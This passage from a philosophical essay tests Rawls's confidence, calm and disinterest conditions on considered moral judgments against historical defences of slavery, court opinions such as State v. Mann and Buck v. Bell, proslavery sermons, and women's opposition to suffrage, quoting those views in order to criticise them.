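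These findings mainly concern what the defenders argued, while the confidence condition depends on how sure they were. On that point Tise partly agrees with the older account. According to the reviews, he found that the defence of slavery grew more intense in the United States as abolitionists attacked it, especially after the pamphlets of 1835, and that the same happened in the West Indies during slavery's last years. So there is fairly good evidence that confidence rose among people who published or made speeches, but the evidence about ordinary slaveowners is much weaker. If most of them still thought slavery an evil in the 1830s, the condition would have removed more of the support for slavery than Calhoun's speech suggests.

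It is also hard to tell how much of this confidence was sincere. *Can These Be The Sons of Their Fathers*, a thesis on the Virginia debate, argues that defenders of slavery stopped apologising for it because the apology had become dangerous. Their opponents said that the state could act against an evil that threatened public safety, so calling slavery an evil helped to justify emancipation. Calhoun reasons similarly when he warns that one concession would lead to another. Rawls's condition applies to the confidence a person actually has, which nobody can measure from a speech. A man with good reasons to sound certain may also convince himself in time.

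### Mill on opinions that rest on feeling

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill expected the same pattern in the debate about women. He opens *The Subjection of Women* (1869) by explaining why he expects his task to be hard even though he thinks the arguments favor him. Refuting an argument may weaken an opinion that people hold because of it, he says, but an opinion rooted in feeling "gains rather than loses in stability" when the arguments go against it. Its holders conclude that their feeling must have some deeper ground the arguments do not reach, and as long as the feeling lasts, they keep producing new arguments to replace the refuted ones.

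The defence of slavery developed much as Mill describes. Faust notes that Dew relied more on property rights than his followers did. They turned increasingly to religion, moral philosophy and science, and to the idea that masters were moral guardians of their slaves. Slavery's defenders changed their reasons but kept their conclusion, and they became more certain of it.

Mill also asks what experience could support his opponents' confidence. He allows that a custom's being widespread counts in its favour if people adopted it after trying the alternatives. But no society had tried treating women as equals and then gone back. Men's rule over women had begun with superior strength, and it seemed natural because people were used to it. Mill asks whether any form of domination ever did not seem natural to those who held it, and mentions Aristotle and the slaveowners of the American South.

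Nobody recorded how confident Mill's opponents were, but the early American polls give a rough indication for a later period. In Gallup's 1937 poll about a woman president, only 3 per cent answered neither yes nor no. Excluding only people who could not make up their minds would therefore still have left a majority saying no. This figure does not measure confidence directly, because a person can answer a pollster and still be unsure.

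Mill's account does not show that opinions resting on feeling are false. Henry's opposition to slavery rested on feeling too. He says that slavery offends our first impression of right and wrong, and he praises the Quakers for trusting their consciences over learned preachers. Abolitionists also held their view more firmly when people attacked it. If both sides become surer under attack, their confidence is weak evidence of which side is right.

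### What confidence measures

A person may be confident because the case is clear. Nearly everyone is certain that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, and they have good reason to be, since they can't think of any consideration that would change their judgment. The condition needs this kind of confidence. But people can also be confident out of habit or because no one has contradicted them, and this confidence may feel the same to the person who has it.

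Jefferson's remark about familiar manners describes the effect of habit. Someone who has seen slavery every day since childhood no longer sees it as needing justification. Calhoun describes the effect of contradiction when he argues that the Senate should not even discuss the petitions, because "the most unquestionable right may be rendered doubtful" once people treat it as open to dispute. His argument also implies that some of his side's certainty depended on avoiding debate.

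Southerners largely avoided that debate. The mail was interrupted, and Daly reports that Southerners also drove out people who questioned the morality of slaveholding, and that public dissent from the view that the South was superior was rare and met with violence. The Presbyterian, Methodist and Baptist churches split into Northern and Southern branches over slavery, and Southern ministers then controlled their own newspapers. Southerners still knew that abolitionists disagreed with them, but they seldom heard the disagreement from a neighbour or a preacher they trusted. Henry, by contrast, admitted his doubts in a private letter to a man he admired, at a time when he risked very little by doing so.

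People become confident in a view when they are used to it and rarely hear it challenged. If everyone in a society agrees, this happens whether the view is true or false. Right and wrong judgments on that question will therefore pass the confidence condition at about the same rate, so the condition will not raise the proportion that are right. It works better where people disagree, because a person has then at least had to hear the other side.

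Even how clear a case seems can depend on who is missing from the discussion. In the part of the *Review* that Mark reprints, Dew sets out to demonstrate that slaves are morally unfit for freedom. He cites penitentiary reports from Virginia, which showed one conviction a year for every 16,000 white people, one for every 22,000 slaves and one for every 5,000 free Black people. He treats the difference as evidence that freedom leads Black people into crime. But as any slave could have told him, owners could punish slaves themselves without involving a court, so the reports would have missed many of the slaves' offences. Having numbers probably made Dew more confident than he should have been.

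### Should hesitant judgments be discarded?

The confidence condition admits confident errors, and some philosophers object that it also excludes judgments worth keeping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that leaving out some of a person's moral judgments seems self-defeating if the aim is to describe that person's moral capacity. Raz says a hesitant judgment is more likely to be rejected during reflection, but that this is no reason to exclude it before reflection begins.

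Carl Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, uses an example to argue for dropping the confidence condition. Two principles, P and Q, each give a verdict on the same ten cases. A person agrees with all ten of P's verdicts, but only weakly. She agrees with one of Q's verdicts with complete confidence and has no confidence in the other nine. If she applies the confidence condition first, only the one confident judgment remains, and Q looks like the better principle. Knight grants that this judgment might be important enough to outweigh the ten weak ones, but he objects that the condition excludes the weak ones without weighing them against it.

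A young Southerner in 1835 could have been in much the same position. He is certain that the Bible permits slavery, but he feels uneasy when a trader separates a mother from her children, when an overseer whips an old man, and when he hears a slave praying for freedom. He does not trust any of these feelings enough to call it a judgment against slavery. The confidence condition would keep his belief about the Bible and discard his unease, although the unease might have corrected the rest of his moral outlook.

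Such doubts do sometimes grow. John Woolman, the Quaker who wrote against slavery in 1754, says in his *Journal* that as a young man he was uneasy about writing a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it because his employer had told him to and the buyer was an elderly Quaker, but he told them both that he thought slaveholding was inconsistent with Christianity. Afterwards he thought he should have asked to be excused, and when another man asked him to write a similar document, he refused. If Woolman had followed a rule to disregard his unease until he was certain, this change might have been delayed or prevented. Rawls's version of the rule could obstruct it a second time, because he also requires people to be confident when they revise a judgment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

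The best defence of the confidence condition is practical. People have passing reactions to almost everything, and many of these depend on mood or on how a question is worded. Nobody can find principles that account for all of them. Knight reports that T. M. Scanlon sees nothing wrong with trying to account for judgments people hold with little confidence, but thinks the confident ones may be a good place to start. Jefferson's suspicion that Black people were inferior shows that hesitant judgments can be harmful as well as helpful, so including all of them also has drawbacks.

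Scanlon's version is easier to defend than Rawls's because it only determines which judgments to consider first. A person could begin with firm judgments and return to the hesitant ones before accepting any principle, or give the hesitant ones less weight from the start. Either method would still count the young Southerner's unease, and would keep Jefferson's suspicion only if it withstood the evidence against it. But Calhoun's judgment would still get full weight under both methods.

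## Would a demand for calm have removed them?

We cannot tell from a printed speech such as Calhoun's whether the speaker was calm. Court opinions are better evidence, because judges write them after hearing arguments and have time to revise. In a passage from his *Restatement* that Rechnitzer and Schmidt quote, Rawls writes that the positions of judges, umpires and referees encourage impartiality, so that people can see their verdicts as "approximating considered judgments, so far as the case allows". If calm protects people from grave moral errors, it should have protected judges.

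A judge may enforce a law he thinks immoral, so his verdict does not always express his own moral judgment. Judges also write in a measured tone by convention, whatever their mood. Passages in which a judge explains what he himself thinks is right are therefore the most useful for the test.

### A judge who set his feelings aside

In 1828 John Mann, a destitute sea captain in Edenton, North Carolina, hired an enslaved woman named Lydia from the guardian of the orphaned girl who owned her. On 1 March 1829 he began to punish Lydia for what the trial court called "a small offence". She ran, and he shot and wounded her. According to AAIHS's *State v. Mann*, a jury of twelve slaveowners convicted him of assault, because they thought a man who hired a slave had less power over her than an owner did. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction with no recorded dissent.

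Mann's prosecutors had compared a master to a parent or a teacher, whom the law punishes for excessive force. Judge Thomas Ruffin answers in his opinion that parents and teachers use force for the young person's own good, while slavery exists for the master's profit and the public's safety. He says no argument could convince slaves that they have a duty to work for someone else's benefit, so they will obey only if the master has "uncontrolled authority over the body". He adds that this authority would fail if slaves could appeal to a court. Ruffin concludes that the state cannot prosecute an owner for beating a slave, and he gives a hirer the same protection. NCpedia's *State v. John Mann* adds that the state could still prosecute an owner for killing a slave, and that an owner could sue a hirer for damages.

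Greene and Muller (*Introduction*, 2009) call this the coldest and starkest defence of slavery's brutality in any American judicial opinion. Yet Ruffin begins by describing a severe struggle "between the feelings of the man, and the duty of the magistrate". He says he feels the harshness of his rule as deeply as anyone can, and that as a principle of moral right "every person in his retirement must repudiate it". By "retirement" he means private life.

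That remark gives Rawls some support. Ruffin thought that anyone who considered the rule quietly would see that it was wrong, and if this had been his only moral judgment, the calm condition would have admitted the right answer. But he also judged that a court should uphold the rule, because slavery could not survive without it and judges who tried to correct the evil would do worse. This second judgment decided the case, and Ruffin did not reach it in a hurry. Three drafts of the opinion survive among his papers. *'Our Experiences Make Us Who We Are'* (Lowe 2023) reports that Ruffin had doubted slavery as a student in New Jersey in 1804 and had written to his father for help. His father replied that, whatever the moral qualms, Southern slavery had to rest on "servile fear". Lowe finds striking similarities between this letter and the opinion Ruffin wrote 25 years later.

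Ruffin's composure may even have made the result worse. Brophy (2009), in *Thomas Ruffin*, argues that Ruffin kept legal logic apart from the "warm sentiments of the heart", which might have led him to a more humane decision. An opinion from his court in *State v. Reed*, an 1823 case about the killing of a slave, does appeal to such sentiments. It rejects the idea that a master has absolute power over a slave's life as "abhorrent to the hearts" of anyone whom Christianity has influenced. The comparison is loose because Ruffin's case concerned wounding rather than killing, but a North Carolina judge could evidently reason from feeling in a legal opinion.

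Ruffin had a large stake in the answer. He was one of the biggest planters in his part of the state, and the Advisory Commission on Portraits' *Report and Recommendation to the Supreme Court of North Carolina* (2020) describes him as an active participant in the slave trade. The commission also recounts that, while on the court, he severely beat Bridget, a woman enslaved by an acquaintance, because she gave him "a look of insolent audacity". He seems to have lost his temper easily, even though he wrote so deliberately about a master's violence.

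He also got facts wrong. He claims that owners' self-interest, their affection for their slaves and the community's disgust at cruelty had made the treatment of slaves mild. But in 1824 a slaveowning neighbour had written to Ruffin to complain of the "evil and barbarous Treatment" of Ruffin's own slaves. Ruffin also says that a court could not set its own notions against the judgment of everybody else. He was writing about owners, but he extended their immunity to hirers just after twelve slaveowners had convicted one. He may also have been wrong that Mann was still Lydia's hirer, because Mann had leased her for 1828 and it is unclear whether anyone renewed the contract. Legal History Blog's *Greene on State v. Mann* (2009) suggests that Ruffin used this ambiguity to widen the rule, since his later drafts protect anyone with "possession and command of the slave".

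### Courtesy and contempt in the Supreme Court

Ruffin felt uneasy about his decision, but Justice Joseph Bradley of the United States Supreme Court expressed no unease in 1873 when he explained why Illinois could refuse to let Myra Bradwell practise law. The introduction to a reprint of Bradley's opinion in *Bradwell v. Illinois* describes her as the publisher of a widely respected journal, the *Chicago Legal News*, and says the Illinois court agreed she was qualified. Her lawyer argued that the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects the privileges of citizens, opened the professions to women as it did to Black men. The U.S. Supreme Court's report of the case lists no opposing counsel, so the justices heard only her side.

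They ruled against her by eight votes to one. Justice Samuel Miller's majority opinion rests on the narrow ground that practising law is not a privilege of United States citizenship, and contains no claim about women's abilities. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who was ill, dissented but published no opinion. He died three weeks later, according to the National Constitution Center's *Bradwell v. Illinois*.

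Bradley agreed with the result but for different reasons, and two other justices joined him. He writes that women's "natural and proper timidity and delicacy" makes them unfit for many occupations. In his view, a wife with a separate career goes against the harmony of the family, and the Creator intends women to be wives and mothers. His tone is courteous. He gives his "heartiest concurrence" to movements that open suitable occupations to women, and nothing in the opinion suggests that he was angry or afraid.

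Bradley was not competing with Bradwell for clients, so he had no direct stake, although men in general benefited from keeping women out of the professions. His factual claim about women's timidity fitted Bradwell badly, but he did not think exceptions mattered. He admitted that many women never marry, and replied that the rules of society "cannot be based upon exceptional cases". Better evidence about Bradwell would therefore not have changed his mind, because he also made the error of value of thinking that a role he considered right for most women justified closing a profession to all of them. The day before he ruled against Bradwell, according to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court denies the practice of law to women*, he had dissented in another case because a New Orleans law infringed people's freedom of contract. He was calm on both days, but he did not extend that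 freedom to Bradwell.

*Buck v. Bell* (1927) is a similar test of the calm condition, though it did not concern slavery or the exclusion of women. A 1924 Virginia law allowed state institutions to sterilise inmates whom officials considered to have hereditary "insanity" or "imbecility". The superintendent of one institution chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old inmate who had a baby and whose mother was also an inmate. He petitioned the institution's board, which ordered the operation, and the Virginia courts affirmed the order. The Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one, and Justice Pierce Butler dissented without an opinion.

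In *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes (1927) first reviews the law's safeguards, which included notice to the inmate, a hearing and several appeals, and finds that officials followed them scrupulously. He accepts the lower court's finding that Buck was likely to have "socially inadequate offspring". He then argues that a state that can ask its best citizens to die for it can ask a smaller sacrifice from people who "sap the strength of the State", and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covers sterilisation. He concludes, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." An encyclopedia entry on the case calls the opinion "notable for epigram and insensitivity".

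Holmes was 86 and had no apparent stake in the case. He mentions the danger of "being swamped with incompetence", but his tone is brisk and assured. His contempt stands out, and the calm condition does not exclude it, because a contemptuous person need not be upset or frightened. He was also badly wrong about the facts. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck had made normal progress at school, that her daughter had been on the honour roll, and that Buck's own lawyer had sat on the institution's board and barely defended her. The procedure that reassured Holmes had not protected her. According to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*, almost 70,000 people in the United States were sterilised under such programmes, about 20,000 of them in California.

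Historians remember these three opinions because they are notorious, so they are no guide to how often calm judges go wrong.

### A sermon on the duties of masters

A minister has as much time to reflect as a judge and doesn't have to apply a statute. James Henley Thornwell, a Presbyterian theologian in South Carolina whom contemporaries called "the Calhoun of the Church", preached *The Rights and Duties of Masters* in Charleston in May 1850, at the dedication of a church built for the religious instruction of Black people. As Opderbeck describes it in *James Henley Thornwell on "The Rights and Duties of Masters"*, Thornwell's argument concedes far more than Calhoun's did.

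Thornwell rejects the theory, popular with some Southern scientists, that the races had separate origins. He says the Black man is "of one blood with ourselves" and is not ashamed to call him a brother. He admits that slavery is part of the curse that sin brought into the world, like poverty and disease, and that the first enslavement of Africans was violent and wrong. But he thinks a relationship that began wrongly can still create real duties. He holds that everyone has the same basic human rights, along with particular duties that come with a role, such as parent, child, master or slave. His text is from the New Testament letter to the Colossians, which tells masters to give their servants what is "just and equal". He infers that a master has a right to a slave's labour but does not own the person.

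That last point was legally false. South Carolina classed slaves as personal property, and Opderbeck calls Thornwell's account of the law wildly inaccurate. But Opderbeck doubts that the sermon was merely cynical, because Thornwell was a careful scholar whose view of slavery followed from deeper beliefs about the Bible and about how slowly God changes societies.

The sermon is heated in places. Revolutions had broken out across Europe in 1848, and Thornwell tells his listeners that the conflict over slavery sets "atheists, socialists, communists, red republicans, jacobins" against the friends of order. Strictly applied, the calm condition might exclude that passage but keep the argument about duties, which does not depend on it.

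### Fear and anger among the defenders

Many defenders of slavery were much less calm. From May 1836 until December 1844, the House of Representatives set aside every petition about slavery without discussion under a gag rule. Southern members had called the petitions an insult, and some threatened that their states would leave the Union. But anger does not explain every vote for the rule, since many Northern Democrats supported it to hold their party together.

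Fear of revolt went deeper. ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina, reports that after Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831, more enslavers came to agree that their power had to be absolute. Ruffin had alluded to the danger two years earlier, when he wrote that the authorities could relax their control once white people sufficiently outnumbered Black people. *State v. Mann Exhumed* (Greene, 2009) places Ruffin's opinion among the writings of an "increasingly defensive slaveholding elite".

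So the calm condition would have removed part of the support for slavery. A planter who demanded harsher laws in the weeks after the revolt because he feared for his children was frightened in Rawls's sense. But the condition would also have removed the judgments of some Virginians who responded to the same fear by calling for emancipation, usually with a plan to deport the people they freed.

The planter could also have made the same judgment again once he was calm. The condition excludes what he thinks while he is frightened, but not the same opinion a year later, when his fear has become a settled belief that slaves are dangerous. Ruffin reasons calmly from this danger, and Dew wrote his *Review* only after the panic had passed.

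### Judgments made in anger

The calm condition can also exclude judgments that were right. William Lloyd Garrison opened the first issue of his antislavery newspaper, *The Liberator*, on 1 January 1831 with a defence of his tone. He knew that many people objected to his severe language, but asked whether there was not cause for it. He wrote that he would be "as harsh as truth" and that he did not wish to think, speak or write about slavery with moderation. He compared calls for moderation to telling a man whose house is on fire to give a moderate alarm.

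Frederick Douglass made a similar case in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852, after an antislavery society asked him to speak about Independence Day. He imagines a listener who thinks that abolitionists would persuade more people if they argued more and denounced less. Douglass asks what is left to argue. Slaveholders, he says, already admit that a slave is a human being by making laws that hold slaves responsible for crimes. He says that Virginia punishes a Black man with death for seventy-two crimes, and a white man for only two of them. He concludes that the moment needs "scorching irony, not convincing argument".

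The demand for calm applies to the state in which a person makes a judgment, and people can angrily express a judgment they reached calmly. If it applied to language instead, it would discard Garrison and Douglass and keep Bradley and Holmes. Garrison very probably reached his judgment calmly. In the same editorial, he withdraws his earlier support for gradual abolition, which he says he had accepted without reflection in July 1829, and notes that he had already withdrawn it in print that September. His judgment was therefore more than a year old when he defended it so fiercely. Douglass prepared his speech in advance and chose irony because he thought his audience needed it.

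This reply rescues both men, but it does not fully answer Garrison, who refuses even to *think* with moderation. He seems to believe that someone who can consider slavery without anger has not understood it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt defend a more cautious version of this idea. They argue that strong emotions can draw people's attention to things they overlook or repress when calm, including injustices they don't yet have words for. Harriet Beecher Stowe relied on something like this when she wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, believing, according to Brophy, that Americans could not debate the Fugitive Slave Act if they knew what slavery was. A reader who wept over the novel and decided that slavery was wrong might still think so a month later, but she might never have reached that judgment without first being upset.

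A more lenient calm condition could admit any judgment that its holder would also make when calm. It would admit the judgments of Stowe's reader, Garrison and Douglass, but also that of the congressman who demanded the gag rule in a fury, if he would have made the same demand when calm. The condition would exclude only judgments that disappear with the mood that produced them, and the defence of slavery had persisted through many changes of mood.

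The lenient version also works poorly for people who are never safe enough to be calm. When Lydia ran from Mann, she presumably judged, in terror, that he had no right to beat her. Rawls's wording excludes that judgment because she was frightened. Slavery, as Ruffin and his father both described it, worked by keeping slaves frightened, so a master could disqualify his slaves' judgments through the treatment they objected to. Under the lenient version, someone would have to estimate what Lydia would have thought in safety, and in North Carolina the people with the authority to do that were men like Ruffin. A demand for calm could separate a panicked call for harsher laws from a settled policy, but on slavery itself it favoured people who could consider the question at leisure over people who lived in fear of a master.

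## Would a demand for disinterest have removed them?

Judge Ruffin wrote his opinion in *State v. Mann* calmly, but he was a large planter, so Rawls's disinterest condition would have excluded his judgment. It would also have excluded the judgments of Jefferson, Calhoun and Thornwell, who all owned slaves. Neither of the other conditions excludes so many well-known defenders of slavery. There is good reason to exclude them, because a man who lives on other people's unpaid work has a strong motive to think it just.

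Rechnitzer and Schmidt ultimately reject the condition, but they give two arguments for it. If self-interest explains why a person holds a judgment, the judgment is less credible, and so is any theory that relies on it. One could also argue that moral judgments are impartial by nature, so a judgment made out of self-interest is not a moral judgment.

But in 1860 about three-quarters of white families in the slave states owned no slaves, and almost nobody in the free states owned any. To find out how much a demand for disinterest would have achieved, we have to look at people who owned no slaves and defended slavery anyway.

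### Northern ministers

Tise's study of proslavery writing includes a collective biography of 275 clergymen who published defences of slavery. Hale (2017), a Baptist writer who summarises that part of the study in *The list*, says these men wrote almost half of all the defences published in America. According to an essay on the history website Bunk, southern ministers alone wrote most of them. The two figures cannot both be right if they cover the same publications, but on either count ministers wrote a very large share.

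Many of the 275 had ties to the North. Hale reports that Massachusetts produced as many of them as Georgia, and that northerners dominated the generation born before 1800, although southerners led the movement later. Of those who graduated from an American college, 60 per cent did so north of the Mason-Dixon line, and Yale trained more of them than any other college. About three-quarters of the 275 attended college, so men with northern degrees made up at most about 45 per cent of the whole group.

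A northern degree is also weak evidence of what a man stood to gain from slavery, since Calhoun, a slaveholder, had one. According to the University of Georgia Press, which published Tise's book, the defence of slavery often came south with ministers from New England. Once such a minister had a pulpit in Charleston, slaveholders helped to pay his salary and he could buy slaves himself. The test therefore needs individual ministers who stayed in the North.

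Nehemiah Adams, the pastor of a Congregational church in Boston, spent three months in Georgia, South Carolina and Virginia in 1854 for the health of an invalid. In *South-Side View of Slavery*, he says that few professional men in the North had less connection with the South. He had helped to draft a protest by New England clergymen against the extension of slavery into Kansas and Nebraska, and signed it just before he left. He also says that private worries had kept him from thinking about public questions, and he believes this left his mind better prepared to receive impressions "dispassionately".

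He expected to find "the whole black population cowed down". Instead, the slaves who unloaded his boat at Savannah joked and laughed, and he was soon laughing with them. In the city's squares he admired the well-dressed nurses and their affection for the white children in their care. He assumed one man was free because of his graceful bow, but a friend told him the man was a neighbour's slave.

Adams condemned slave auctions and the domestic slave trade. But LaFauci explains in *A South-Side View of Slavery*, an encyclopedia entry on the book, that Adams concluded the North should stop interfering and let the South reform slavery, and perhaps eventually dismantle it, in its own way. He described reforms that southerners were considering, such as legal marriage for slaves and a ban on separating children under thirteen from their parents. He also thought that Black people, if freed, could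 not live peacefully beside white people, and would have to remain slaves or go to Liberia. Adams owned no slaves and had publicly opposed slavery, yet he came to think that slaveholders should decide how long it lasted. He admits, however, that while writing he learned things that left him unable, for a time, to speak of slavery except to condemn it.

John Henry Hopkins, the Episcopal bishop of Vermont, expressed less doubt. In 1861 he argued that slavery is not a sin because the Bible does not forbid it. In a sentence quoted in sermon notes from Greenville Oaks Church of Christ, he said that his education, habits and social position all inclined him to condemn slavery. He said he would gladly have done so if feelings could settle the question, but as a Christian he had to submit his "weak and erring intellect" to God. If this is true, Hopkins did more than disinterest requires, because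 he was biased against slavery and set that bias aside.

Both men had a reason to present themselves this way, since readers trust a witness who seems to have no stake. Slavery's supporters also used their writings. LaFauci notes that southern newspapers praised Adams's book for its fairness. In *A Reply to the "Bible View of Slavery"* (1863), Drisler complains that a political association in New York had reissued Hopkins's essay to influence an election in Pennsylvania. Adams and Hopkins may have been sincere, but people with a stake in the question helped to decide which disinterested opinions the public read. The disinterest condition cannot correct for this, because it concerns only the person making the judgment.

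### How far does an interest reach?

A planter had a direct interest in slavery, because abolition would have taken his property. Many people who owned no slaves had a diffuse interest, because slavery gave them cheaper goods, higher status or a social order they wanted to keep. Northern mills spun cotton that slaves had picked, northern merchants shipped it, and people all over the country wore it.

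Princeton Seminary (2024) found this kind of interest in its own history. The seminary, in New Jersey, never owned slaves as an institution, but some of its early donations came from slaveowners and from congregations involved in slave ownership. For a few years in the 1830s it also invested much of its endowment in southern banks that were financing slavery's expansion, and it lost heavily after the financial panic of 1837. According to Hale, more of Tise's proslavery writers came from this seminary than from any other. A professor there who wrote in defence of slavery worked for an institution that had profited from it, though he did not depend on slavery as a planter did.

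Ministers could also gain status by defending slavery. *Providence and Prestige* (2026) argues that the pursuit of prestige helped sustain proslavery theology among southern clergy, and that even well-paid men in prestigious pulpits worried about their standing. More than half of Tise's ministers reached influential city pulpits. This explanation fits Charleston better than Vermont, where defending slavery was unlikely to win a minister admirers.

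Fear of disorder is a more likely motive for the northerners. Tise traces the early northern defences of slavery to conservatives who were alarmed by the French Revolution and thought that abolitionists would undermine society. Hopkins published his argument as the Union was breaking apart. His church had many southern members, and he wanted to hold the church together. After the war he helped to reunite it. Peace between North and South would have benefited him and nearly everyone else who was free.

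A person with nothing to gain can also learn his opinions from people who do have something to gain, which might be called an inherited interest. Harriet Jacobs, who had escaped from slavery in Edenton, the town where John Mann shot Lydia, accused Adams of something similar in *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861). She mentions his book by name, and according to LaFauci's summary, she charged that slaveholders tricked visiting clergymen into seeing only the best side of slavery.

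Adams had seen part of this danger and applied a version of Rawls's condition to his witnesses, but most of them still came from the side that profited from slavery. For matters he had not observed himself, he preferred to quote physicians, because they knew all classes of people and had little of their wealth in slaves. But planters paid physicians to treat their slaves and to certify them as healthy before a sale. Adams also checked his statements by sending questions to several southern gentlemen. One was Henry Wise, a prominent Virginia politician and slaveholder, whose reply Adams took as confirmation. When Adams first saw slaves, on the boat to Savannah, he wanted to speak to them but did not yet feel enough at home.

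How many judgments the condition removes depends on which of these interests count. Rawls's 1951 version covered only immediate and personal gain, which is close to direct interest as defined here. That version removes the planters' judgments and keeps those of Adams, Hopkins and Justice Bradley. If diffuse interest counts too, the condition probably removes theirs as well, along with those of the many poor white southerners who owned no slaves but ranked above all enslaved people.

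A demand for disinterest would also have removed many of slavery's critics. Some northern workers opposed the spread of slavery because they did not want to compete with unpaid labour, and Garrison made his living from an antislavery newspaper. Anyone who wore cheap cotton gained a little from slavery, whatever they thought of it. If the demand also covered the interests of the people who taught a judge their moral views, it would leave almost no judges, because everyone learns their first moral views from somebody, and few people know what their teachers stood to gain.

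A few abolitionists refused the benefits of slavery by buying only sugar and cotton that free workers had produced. They could claim to have almost no interest in slavery, direct or diffuse, but they had given up slave-grown goods because they already thought slavery was wrong. If only such people could meet the condition of disinterest, it would give the right answer about slavery by selecting judges for their opinion, which is the circularity Rawls had tried to avoid in 1951.

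### Judgments against one's own interest

Rawls's condition also excludes judgments people make against their own interest. It therefore excludes Patrick Henry's belief that slavery was wrong, since he stood to lose his slaves if Virginians acted on it. It also excludes the later antislavery judgment of William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina planter and Baptist minister who appears among Tise's 275. After publishing a defence of slavery, Brisbane changed his mind, bought back slaves he had sold, and freed them.

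It seems perverse to distrust these two judgments because the people who made them had interests that favoured the opposite view. Courts often treat a statement against the speaker's interest as more believable, because people seldom make one without good reason. The condition would be more sensible if it excluded only judgments that favour the person making them.

This revised condition keeps the judgments of Henry and Brisbane, but it also admits the judgments of women who opposed women's suffrage. In June 1889 the London monthly *The Nineteenth Century* published "An Appeal Against Female Suffrage", drafted by the novelist Mary Ward and signed by 104 women. The signatories welcomed women's work on school boards and in the care of the poor and the sick. But they argued that women took no practical part in Parliament's main concerns, which were war, finance, heavy industry and foreign affairs,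 and that party politics would damage the influence women already had. The magazine invited its female readers to add their names, and many did.

These women had no obvious direct interest in their answer. The suffrage bills of the time would mostly have given the vote to single women and widows with property, so many of the married signatories would have gained nothing, and the unmarried ones were arguing against their own right to vote. They did have a more diffuse interest, because many were the wives or daughters of prominent men and already had some influence over public affairs, which a wider franchise might have made less valuable.

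One signatory was Beatrice Potter, later famous as the social reformer Beatrice Webb. She publicly withdrew her opposition in 1906 and afterwards called her signature a false step. She later thought she had opposed women's suffrage because she had never suffered the disadvantages other women complained of. She thought this lack of a personal grievance had misled her, though it might have made her look like a better judge.

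Massachusetts held an advisory vote in November 1895 on whether women should be able to vote in town and city elections, and women who registered could take part. Men voted against by about 187,000 to 87,000. About 22,200 women voted yes and fewer than 900 voted no, but only about 4 per cent of the women entitled to register voted. Opponents of suffrage had advised women to stay at home, and afterwards claimed those who had not voted as supporters.

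That claim goes beyond the evidence. Some women surely stayed away because they opposed suffrage, but others may not have cared, or may not have thought an advisory vote worth registering for, so the referendum can't show how many were opposed. The polls described earlier are better evidence of what women thought, though they came decades later. The referendum does illustrate a problem for Rawls's original wording. Every woman in Massachusetts stood to gain a vote, which would dilute every man's, so nobody in the state could have judged the question without a stake in it.

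### The people with the most at stake

Even the revised condition excludes an enslaved woman's judgment that slavery is wrong, because the judgment favours her. Kelly and McGrath give a modern example, the proposition that a person of colour should not receive less consideration because of being a person of colour. When a person of colour makes this judgment, it is closely tied to their own interests, so Rawls's condition seems to exclude it. Kelly and McGrath think this is the wrong result, because the person has very good reason to believe the proposition, even though its truth would also benefit them, and would be mistaken to set it aside.

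Edward (2022), in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, replies that the person can do without the judgment. Suppose they start instead by judging that a university was wrong to fire Sally for her height, David for his weight, and John-Peter for his tattoo, since none of these affected the job. A general principle that accounts for all three judgments will also forbid discrimination by skin colour. The person therefore reaches the same principle from judgments in which they have less at stake.

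An enslaved woman in Virginia in 1830 might start from judgments she gains little from, such as that North African pirates did wrong when they enslaved American sailors, that a kidnapper does wrong when he sells a free white man, and that a farmer does wrong when he refuses to pay a hired hand. These judgments fit the principle that nobody may own another person or take their work by force. But her owner could accept all three and explain them by a narrower principle that protects only white people. To choose between the two principles, she needs a judgment about the enslavement of Black people.

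She could separate the two principles by using a judgment about slaves in Brazil, whose freedom would do nothing for her. But that judgment presumably comes from the same experience as her conviction about herself. If her interest has distorted her conviction about herself, it has probably distorted the judgment about Brazil too, so the substitution gives little protection against bias. Edward's example works because his readers already agree that skin colour matters no more to a job than height does, which was the point in dispute in 1830. He acknowledges in a footnote that some groups have suffered so much prejudice that they may need explicit rules against discrimination, and he suggests that people concerned about this may do better with a different approach from Rawls's.

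Rechnitzer and Schmidt think the example from Kelly and McGrath rests on an uncharitable reading of Rawls. They read the condition as requiring people to regard the matter as neutrally as they can and consider whether they would still accept the judgment if it did not affect them. The condition excludes the judgment only if someone holds it purely out of self-interest. A person of colour who would also object to discrimination against others easily meets the condition.

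For an enslaved woman, the question would be whether she would still condemn slavery if she were free. Some people's lives come close to answering it. Frederick Douglass and Harriet Jacobs went on condemning slavery after friends bought their legal freedom. Olaudah Equiano bought his own freedom in 1766, and about ten years later he helped choose and buy slaves for a plantation in Central America. He did not publish his attack on the slave trade until 1789.

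Many Roman freedmen seem never to have made that change. Pliny the Elder reports that one of them, Gaius Caecilius Isidorus, left 4,116 slaves when he died in 8 BC. Such men had been enslaved and then profited from slavery. Buying slaves does not prove that the buyer thinks slavery is just, as Patrick Henry's letter shows, and very few freedmen left any record of their moral views. But if many of them objected only to their own enslavement, as their behaviour suggests, the test Rechnitzer and Schmidt propose would exclude that objection, which is useful.

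The test is less useful against slavery's defenders, because it may readmit the planter's judgment along with the enslaved woman's. A planter who asked himself whether he would still think slavery just if he owned no slaves could answer yes, and he could point to Adams and Hopkins, northerners who owned no slaves and agreed with him. He might be fooling himself, but so might anyone who answers a question about what they would think in different circumstances.

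Asking people to imagine themselves unaffected can also make them set aside relevant knowledge. Webb thought she had misjudged women's suffrage because she had never felt the disadvantages herself, and Adams misjudged slavery partly because he saw it as a guest. An enslaved woman knew what happened when no visitor was looking. To judge as someone in Adams's position would, she would have had to keep this knowledge while ignoring her own wish to be free, and the two are hard to separate.

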